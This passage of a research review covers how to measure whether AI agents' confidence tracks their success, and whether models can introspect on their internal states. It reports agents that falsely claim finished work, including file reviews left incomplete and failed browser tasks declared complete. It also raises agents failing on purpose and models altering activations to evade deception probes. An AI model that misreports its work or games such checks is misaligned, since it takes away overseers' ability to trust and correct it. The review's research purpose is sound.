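Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of the tasks in one half of a test and 30% in the other. Its confidence is high for every task in the easy half and low for every task in the hard half, and nothing else affects it. Overall, 75% of its successes have high confidence, compared with 12.5% of its failures. If we pick a success and a failure at random, the success has higher confidence 65.6% of the time and the two are tied 31.3% of the time, so

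AUROC2 = 0.656 + 0.313/2 = 0.81

Within each half, however, every attempt has the same confidence, so AUROC2 is 0.5. The same kind of mixing inflates human scores.

Scoring within each half shows what kind of insight an agent has. Compare this agent with one that can't tell easy tasks from hard ones but notices half of its failures, perhaps by rereading its work, and gives those the lowest confidence:

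| What the agent's confidence depends on | AUROC2 overall | AUROC2 within each half |
|---|---|---|
| Only the difficulty of the task | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Only the failures it notices | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.75 |

The overall score ranks the agent that knows only how difficult each task is above the one that notices failures. That order is right for a manager deciding which tasks to hand over, but someone choosing among finished attempts at the same task needs the reverse.

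A within-half score of 0.5 doesn't always mean the agent judged poorly. If luck alone decides which attempts succeed within each half, no judgement made before the start can score above 0.81 overall. The within-half score matters more once the work has begun, because the agent can then see evidence of how the attempt is going.

### Confidence before, during and after the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) measured both calibration and sensitivity. In one experiment, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying. All the models were overconfident, but most had an AUROC2 above 0.5. Newer and larger models did not generally have a higher AUROC2, although it did rise with capability among Claude models.

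In another experiment, ten models worked on 499 software tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, with up to 70 tool calls each, and estimated their chance of success after every call. Only four of the ten had a significantly higher AUROC2 after finishing than after the first call, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC2 rose at first because they quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, but later fell because their confidence also slowly rose on tasks they failed to solve. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the rest.

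When a model finished a task early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to the remaining steps so that every comparison included the same tasks. Otherwise, the scores for late steps would come only from attempts that were still running, many of which might be going badly.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) also measured calibration and sensitivity, on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A separate agent built on the same model made the judgements, so the experiment tested how well a model judges a copy's work. Before the work, the judge could read the code but not run it. Afterwards, it saw the proposed changes, and in one version it was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

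| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average confidence after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC2 before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC2 after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC2 after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The overconfidence is clear, but the differences in AUROC2 are uncertain. Claude's interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. All three models scored slightly higher before the work. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that this is because plausible-looking code reassures the judge, which may be right, but 100 tasks are too few to establish it.

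Looking for bugs improved calibration in all three models. GPT's confidence fell by about the same amount on successes (0.11) and failures (0.12), so its estimates distinguished the two no better than before. Rescaling GPT's original estimates reduced its calibration error much further, to 0.01, but always estimating 35% would do about as well. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more on failures than on successes, which would be a gain in sensitivity, but neither difference was statistically significant.

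Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% to 17%, below its actual success rate, and it fell slightly more on successes than on failures. This seems to contradict the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, in which the Sonnet models' confidence rose. But the designs differ in several ways, and Kaddour and colleagues prompted the judge to consider signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt.

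Lin and colleagues focused on calibration, testing four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and calculating the error separately at several checkpoints. Pooling the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the work. The models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

Hathidara's is the only one of these studies to separate difficulty from insight into a particular attempt. It calculated sensitivity in four ways:

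- **Pooled:** compare any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one.
- **Between tasks:** average the confidence for each task, then test whether it is higher for tasks the agent tends to solve.
- **Within tasks:** compare successful and failed attempts at the same task.
- **Within tasks at the same step:** compare those attempts only at matching points, so that length has no effect.

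The agent, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, worked in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Hathidara trained it with a reward based on the Brier score, which is best on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success. The table shows the training version with the highest pooled score. The AUROC2 figures cover the first three steps of each attempt.

| | Before training | After training |
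|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC2 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Between-task AUROC2 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Within-task AUROC2 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05 |

Training mainly taught the agent to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. The within-task score includes only tasks where the agent succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, so the apparent gain comes from comparing different sets of tasks, 20 before training and 15 after. On the seven tasks included both times, the score changed by −0.09, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.06. In another simulation, TextWorld, the within-task score improved by 0.07 over the first three steps.

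The large drop in calibration error is less impressive than it looks, because much of it came from learning that success was rare. Average confidence over all steps had been 48%, while only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. That share is lower than the agent's success rate of about 20% because failed attempts were about four times as long as successful ones.

### What agents say when they finish

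Many agents never state a probability but do report that the work is done. Researchers can treat this claim as a two-level confidence rating and score it if they know how often the agent makes it after succeeding and how often after failing.

*CodeActionBench* (2026) provides both figures for agents that wrote code to control a robot. Three set-ups claimed success in 98%, 97% and 88% of their successful attempts, and in 15%, 34% and 27% of their failed ones. For a two-level rating,

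AUROC2 = (1 + claims after successes − claims after failures) / 2

which gives 0.92, 0.82 and 0.81. This calculation treats a missing claim as no claim of success. Some attempts ended because the agent ran out of its allowed budget, so *CodeActionBench* counts missing claims separately from wrong ones.

An agent's claim that it has completed a task carries almost no information if the agent always makes it. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make tasks harder. Four of six text-based agents ended at least 99% of their attempts at these tasks by declaring the task complete, and 54–85% of the attempts they declared complete had failed. In one case, the website falsely confirmed that an item return had gone through, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped without checking the order. The agent misjudged its work because it trusted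 bad evidence, and a test of confidence alone would not reveal that cause.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents' reports on their own work were true. They asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files, then checked the record of each attempt to see which files the model had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 attempts, the model skipped at least one file. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the model explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Models that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as models that had opened every file.

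This result concerns honesty or carelessness in reporting, and Smyth and colleagues make no claim about intent. It shows why researchers should check an agent's account of its work against a record of what it did. It isn't evidence of poor metacognitive sensitivity, because a model might detect that it skipped a file and still leave this out of the report.

### Bets, refusals and requests for help

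A test can avoid stated confidence altogether by giving the agent a choice with consequences. If success earns R and failure costs L, an agent that wants the highest average profit should accept a task when its chance of success is above L/(R + L). Other choices have thresholds of their own:

| Choice | Work alone if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| Accept a task that pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure, or decline it | 50% |
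| The same, but failure costs $4 | 80% |
| Answer, or delegate to a teammate who is right 40% of the time | 40% |
| Work alone, or pay a fifth of the value of success for help that guarantees it | 80% |

The choice depends on the agent's confidence and its threshold, so profit is a poor measure of sensitivity. Take the agent that knows only whether a task is in the 90% half or the 30% half, and offer it $1 for success and a $1 penalty for failure:

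| Confidence in easy and hard tasks | Threshold | Tasks accepted | Average profit per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 50% | Easy only | $0.40 |
| 95% and 60% | 50% | All | $0.20 |
| 95% and 60% | 70% | Easy only | $0.40 |
| 95% and 60% | 97% | None | $0 |

Confidence has an AUROC2 of 0.81 in every row, but overconfidence halves the profit in the second row. Caution offsets that loss in the third.

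Barkan and colleagues saw something similar when they offered models a series of nine coding contracts on these terms. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more contracts after failing some, and its profits rose. But its AUROC2 did not improve, and its stated confidence fell only a little. Judged by profit alone, the model would have seemed to get better at telling which tasks it could do.

The models' decisions closely followed a threshold in their stated confidence, and Barkan and colleagues used these thresholds to estimate the models' attitudes to risk. If a model accepts only when its confidence is above 70%, losing a dollar affects its choices about 2.3 times as much as winning one (0.7/0.3). Every model was risk-averse by this measure.

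A high threshold could have other explanations. The models had instructions to decline contracts they were not confident about, and a model that has learned to distrust its own estimates might treat "70%" as an even chance. The agreement between confidence and decisions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the models wrote both in the same reply. Each contract came from a task that either every model in the original group had solved or every one had failed, so a model could do well by recognising which tasks are hard for any model.

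Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, designed two games that don't ask models for their confidence. The games use single questions, but the same designs could work for agents on long tasks. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a teammate's record on 50 questions, then tries to maximize the team's score by choosing whether to answer each new question or delegate it. If our example agent had a teammate who succeeded at 60% of tasks of either kind, each would succeed 60% of the time alone, but delegating the hard tasks would raise the team's success rate to 75%.

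Ackerman compared each decision with whether the model had answered the same question correctly in an earlier test. The analysis controlled for visible clues to difficulty, such as the question's topic and length. Across 17 models and four question sets, the remaining correlation was never above about 0.3. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 ever achieved a team score higher than the better teammate's solo score, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

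Low scores don't necessarily mean poor self-monitoring. OpenAI's models were nearly always too reluctant to delegate, some models would hardly delegate even to a perfect teammate, and answers changed between the test and the game nearly 30% of the time. Some models also relied on misleading clues. For example, they delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those.

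The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question again without its earlier answer, is told that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and has to give a different one. Because models sometimes change their answers anyway, Ackerman also used a neutral prompt, in which the model is told that its response was lost. If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 60% in the game, its score is (60 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 0.5, which is about what the best models scored.

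A model could also change its answer by guessing at random or picking something implausible. Ackerman tested these explanations by checking how accurate the new answers were, whether they matched the model's earlier second choice, and whether the model's answers had become more random. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets. The game doesn't measure confidence, because a model can predict its answer without knowing whether the answer is right.

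Bets and ratings can give different results in people too. In *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency*, Nagamura, Onishi and colleagues (2025) had 204 people listen to a sequence of tones and then decide whether a second sequence matched it. Before the second sequence, one group said whether they remembered the first and the other placed a bet. The groups were similarly accurate, but the betting group had a higher M-ratio for these early judgements.

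The betting group may not have had better insight, because betting that you will answer correctly is a different judgement from saying whether you remember a sound. The safe bet earned one point for a correct answer and lost nothing for a wrong one, while the risky bet earned two points or lost one. The risky bet therefore had the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, and guessing already gives a 50% chance. Someone who cared only about their average score had no reason to choose the safe bet, so those choices may reflect caution or the instruction not to stick to one option. Each person also did only 36 trials at each level of difficulty, and the estimated effects have very wide intervals.

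Requests for help are the hardest choices to interpret. Lin and colleagues note that an agent may need to ask because the instructions are ambiguous, whatever its ability. The agent may also be right not to ask when failure is likely but help would not change the outcome.

### A workable protocol

Researchers could combine these methods in one experiment:

1. **Define success before testing.** Use a check that the agent can't see or change. If a task has several requirements, record the result for each one and ask for a separate probability for each.

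2. **Repeat every task.** If half the tasks have a 90% success rate and half have 30%, six attempts at each of 100 tasks would produce both successes and failures on about 68 of them. With two attempts, only about 30 would be usable for within-task scores.

3. **Ask at fixed points.** Ask for the chance that this attempt will pass the check before the start, after set numbers of steps, and at the end. Keep the available tools and evidence the same across the agents being compared. Carry the last estimate forward when an attempt ends early, and count missing answers separately.

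4. **Run some attempts without these questions.** Asking for confidence might change how the agent works. An agent rewarded only for accurate forecasts could even fail on purpose and predict the failure correctly.

5. **Report calibration and sensitivity separately.** At each point, compare average confidence with the success rate, and give AUROC2 between tasks and within tasks. The within-task score before the start should be near 0.5, because the agent has seen nothing that differs between attempts.

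6. **Compare the agent with simple predictors.** These should include the step number and each task's success rate in other attempts. For estimates made before the start, the true success rates would give the highest possible AUROC2, though measured rates only approximate it. An outside model that sees the same record is another useful comparison. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) studies predictors of this kind, which forecast an agent's success without asking the agent.

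7. **Calculate uncertainty from whole tasks.** Resample tasks, with all their attempts and steps, instead of treating each step as independent. When comparing two agents within tasks, use only tasks on which both agents had mixed results.

8. **Test choices separately from ratings.** In new attempts, offer $1 for success with penalties of $0.25, $1 and $4, which put the profit-maximising threshold at 20%, 50% and 80%. Do not ask for a probability in the same reply. Servajean and Servajean found that models can shift their criterion when a prompt mentions risk, so several penalties are needed to separate an agent's caution from its ability to tell which attempts will succeed.

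## Does a high score show self-monitoring or awareness?

AUROC2, the M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) and meta-I directly test only whether confidence predicts correctness. They don't directly test whether that confidence draws on information about the model's own processing, or whether the model is aware of its own states. People often say that a model "knows what it knows" when its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but the phrase can mean any of these three things.

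A stranger could often predict which questions you would get right in a geography quiz. They would expect you to know the capital of France but not the capital of Burkina Faso, and could rate their confidence in each of your answers before you gave it. If your own ratings predict your errors no better than the stranger's, they may reflect only how hard the questions look to anyone. The agent in the previous section that could only tell easy tasks from hard ones reached an AUROC2 of 0.81 this way. A high M-ratio doesn't rule this out either, because mixing easy and hard questions inflates the ratio.

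### Can an outsider predict the errors as well?

One control is to have an outsider predict the system's errors from the same questions. If the system's own confidence predicts them better, this suggests what philosophers call privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel but others have to infer from your behaviour. If the outsider predicts the errors equally well, the system might still be using private information, but its score is not evidence of that.

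*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applied this control to models' reports of their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they pick words. A model wrote a sentence at a low or high temperature and then judged which it was. Other models made the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence. According to Aoki and colleagues' summary, the model that wrote the sentence was no more accurate than the others. Models generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting, so they seem to have judged by the style of the text.

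Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether models have privileged access to the correctness of their own answers. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from hidden states (the numbers a network computes as it reads a question) whether a model would answer correctly. One probe used that model's own hidden states, and another used those of a different model reading the same question. On the full sets of questions, the probe on the model's own states had no consistent advantage.

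That result is hard to interpret because models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose models A and B each answer 60% of questions correctly, and both succeed or both fail on 80% of them. If B has perfect insight into its own answers and knows nothing about A, its confidence still predicts A's errors with an AUROC of 0.79. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also scored the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The table shows how much higher the AUROC was with a model's own states than with the best outsider's:

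| Model whose errors the probes predict | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.018 | 0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | 0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | 0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | 0.022 | −0.009 |

A model's own states gave a small but significant advantage on the factual questions of TriviaQA where the models disagreed. The advantage grew in the later layers, which would fit a signal from retrieving a stored fact. There was no such advantage on the mathematical problems.

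Even the factual advantage is modest. Judging by the reported figures, the probes on the models' own states scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 on the TriviaQA disagreements, where 0.5 is chance. Some of the measured advantage may also come from using only disagreements, which handicaps the outsider. In the example above, B's insight into its own answers makes it wrong about A every time the two differ. An embedding model avoids this problem because it turns text into numbers but doesn't answer questions. On the full sets, the models' own states slightly outperformed an embedding model on factual questions but not in mathematics, which supports the same conclusion.

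These probes show what information an experimenter can extract from a model. The model's stated confidence may not use it.

### Can a model predict its own behaviour better than others can?

An influential earlier experiment tested whether models have privileged access to their own behaviour in general. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behaviour and GPT-4o to predict Llama's, using the same number of examples. A typical question gave the start of a sentence and asked for the second character of Llama's continuation. Neither model could write out the continuation before answering.

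On tasks not used in training, Llama correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, correctly predicted Llama's behaviour 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o correctly predicted its own behaviour 49.4% of the time, and Llama correctly predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. More training examples did not close the gap. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without further practice at self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour only 21.7%.

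They suggest that the model simulates itself by computing what it would write and then extracting the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a network can't compute a long output in one pass. Llama also lost its advantage in predicting its own behavior when the task was to predict whether it would be swayed by hints or by a follow-up such as "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

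*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model might predict itself better than another model does simply because the two were trained differently. Two nearly identical models would predict each other well, even without access to each other's internal states. A strict test therefore needs to compare the model's predictions about itself with those of a closely similar model.

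Later studies disagree about whether models have a self-advantage. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found one for all three kinds of explanation it tested, even against more capable models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' own explanations of their answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations from other model families that had given the same answers. This was also true of Gemma 3 models, which don't reason at length before answering, so a private record of reasoning can't explain the whole advantage. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour.

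*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how each model's behaviour would change under different conditions. It found no self-advantage, as an outside model predicted these changes as well as the model itself did. Differences between tasks may partly explain the conflict with studies that did find a self-advantage. The exact word a model writes depends on details of its network, but an outside model can learn a general tendency, such as giving in to pressure, from examples.

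### Can models report or control their activations?

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested access to internal states more directly. The researchers gave models sentences about moral and immoral acts, each labeled 0 or 1 according to the model's own activations along one chosen direction while it read the sentence. The models learned to label new sentences more accurately than chance, and did best when the direction separated moral from immoral acts.

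But a model could get those labels right just by judging the morality of the sentence. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) shuffled the moral labels before choosing the direction, so that the direction had no obvious meaning. Accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the more common label. For directions that Ji-An and colleagues had chosen without moral labels, a classifier given only the input words did as well as the models.

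*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) avoided this problem by changing the model's activations while keeping the text the same. Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as "dust", while asking Anthropic's Claude models whether they detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Treated as a two-level confidence rating, these reports have an AUROC of 0.60. The injections didn't make Claude answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

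Singh and colleagues suggest that models may only detect that something is unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they often reported an injected thought on these trials too. Even when the models could choose "prompt manipulation" as a separate answer, they failed to distinguish it from injection. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude could repeat a sentence word for word and also name an unrelated concept injected while it read. That makes it less likely that Claude mistook the injection for text, but it doesn't rule out a general detector of unusual states.

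Success at such tasks may also require little insight. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a pattern into OLMo 3 32B's activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one had changed. The fully pretrained model was right 89.6% of the time, and a probe on its activations was right 99.1% of the time. Early in training, the probe already scored 98.3% while the model was at chance (11.1%). Even in a network with random weights, the probe scored 37.2%. The injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, so a model that finds it may still be unable to report subtler states, such as its reasons for an answer. The model's score also fell to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues injected the pattern six layers later.

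To test whether models can control their internal states, Lindsey asked them to write a fixed sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". The word's activation pattern was stronger when models were told to think about it than when they were told not to. Both instructions mention the word, so the mention alone can't explain the difference.

Aoki and colleagues made the task harder by not telling the models what to change. A model repeated one sentence for 50 turns, received a score after each, and tried to raise it. The score came from a probe that measured, for example, how positive the sentence seemed in the model's activations. The probe's readings drifted upwards whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random. Some settings showed significant control, but the effects were small and inconsistent. *Cross-Model In-Context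 Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), a later study that kept the sentence fixed, found small but significant control in three of ten models.

Privileged access would still not establish self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. The rule depends on internal states that an outsider can't see, but it doesn't represent those states as its own. Similarly, the ideal observer in signal detection theory has an M-ratio of 1 without a separate process that monitors the evidence. To demonstrate such a process, researchers would need tests in which it would produce different reports than ordinary processing would, and ideally evidence from the network's internal workings.

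### Uninformative confidence as a sign of unconscious knowledge

Barrett and colleagues write that type 2 measures can be used to distinguish conscious from unconscious processes in perception and learning. The reasoning resembles that used for blindsight, in which some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can guess well above chance where a light is or which way it moves. If such a person's confidence is no higher for right guesses than for wrong ones, d′ is above zero and meta-d′ is about zero. Many researchers have interpreted this combination as knowledge without awareness, including in healthy people.

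Inferring unconscious knowledge from a chance-level score is risky with faint stimuli, because even an ideal observer's confidence carries little information about whether an answer is right. With a d′ of 0.5, the ideal observer is right on 60% of trials and has an AUROC2 of about 0.58. With 100 trials per experiment, the measured score would differ significantly from 0.5 in only about 30% of experiments. The rest would seem to show unconscious knowledge, even though the observer used all the evidence.

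Higher-order theories of consciousness connect monitoring with experience because they hold that a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. In one version, the brain judges whether activity in its visual system reflects the world or is noise, and we consciously see what it judges to be real. If confidence ratings draw on the same judgement, they are indirect evidence about experience.

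Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on these and other theories to list 14 indicators of consciousness for AI systems. They assumed that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. One indicator, HOT-2, is monitoring that separates reliable perceptual representations from noise. Another, HOT-3, requires a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions that strongly tends to update beliefs in line with such monitoring. They looked for the indicators in how a system works, because a model trained on human text can imitate conscious behaviour. A high AUROC2 is therefore not enough to satisfy HOT-2 or HOT-3.

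*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence for HOT-3. In its experiments, models read false statements that conflicted with what they had learned, such as a text naming Rome as the capital of France. The models then had to predict, from labelled examples, how strongly their activations favoured each belief. Singh and colleagues found that a classifier could make the same predictions from two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without seeing the conflicting text. It was right 48–57% of the time, compared with 42–54% for the models. The task could therefore be done without monitoring any internal conflict, although the comparison doesn't show how the models made their predictions, because the classifier learned from many more examples than the 30 the models saw.

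### When confidence and experience come apart

Confidence can track accuracy without anything that most people would call experience. In the previous section, a counter that lowered its "confidence" at every step of an agent's work reached an AUROC2 of 0.95. Experience also seems possible without confidence that tracks accuracy. Dreams can be vivid although dreamers rarely notice that the events are unreal, and someone who uses a rating scale carelessly may still see a picture well. A defender of higher-order theories could reply that experience depends on automatic monitoring, which explicit ratings measure poorly. That may be right, but then the ratings would be a weaker test of experience.

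Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, compared confidence reports with subjective experience in 204 people. Participants saw a line without knowing which of two tasks would follow. In one, they judged whether the line was longer or shorter than a reference line and reported high or low confidence. In the other, they reproduced its length with a mouse. The researchers biased the judgements of three groups in different ways. The first group saw the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter. For the second, one answer was correct three times as often as the other. The third lost five points for one kind of error and one point for the other.

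All three biases shifted people's answers, and all three shifted the length at which they were least confident. Only the illusion changed the lengths they reproduced. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d:

| Source of bias | Shift in reproduced length | Shift in confidence, two experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion | 1.17 | 0.74 and 0.81 |
| One answer more common | 0.02 | 0.45 and 0.57 |
| Unequal penalties | −0.09 | 0.61 and 0.42 |

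The penalties are the clearest case, because they gave no information about which answer was right. A simple explanation comes from signal detection theory. If people move their answer criterion and base confidence on the distance from it, the point of lowest confidence moves too, even if the line looks the same. Reproducing a line is also a kind of report, so it may not capture experience perfectly. The study shows that a change in confidence is not enough to establish a change in what someone sees. It doesn't show that metacognitive sensitivity is unrelated to experience, because it concerns only where confidence is lowest.

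### Is prediction enough in practice?

For many uses, it doesn't matter why confidence predicts errors. Servajean and Servajean point out that people could focus their checks on the answers a model reports as unreliable. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and reports low confidence in 10% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. Checking the 220 low-confidence answers would find 140 errors, while checking 220 answers at random would find about 44. The benefit doesn't require awareness, and it is the same whether the model monitors itself or merely recognises hard questions. Ratings from an outside model that predicted the errors equally well would be just as useful.

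The source of the confidence matters more when the questions change. A model that has learned which topics usually cause errors may be confidently wrong about a question that looks easy but has a catch. Binder and colleagues treat success on very different questions as evidence of introspection because a link between a question's visible features and the chance of a correct answer is unlikely to carry over to them. A user who can't tell what a model's confidence depends on can still measure how well it tracks accuracy on the new kind of question.

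Researchers might want to ask a model about its goals, or read its activations to detect deception. Both uses depend on more than predicting errors. Asking about goals works only if the model's reports depend on the states they describe. Reading activations can fail if the model learns to change them without changing its behaviour. A high AUROC2 on factual questions doesn't show whether the model's reports depend on its goals, or whether it can learn to change its activations in this way.
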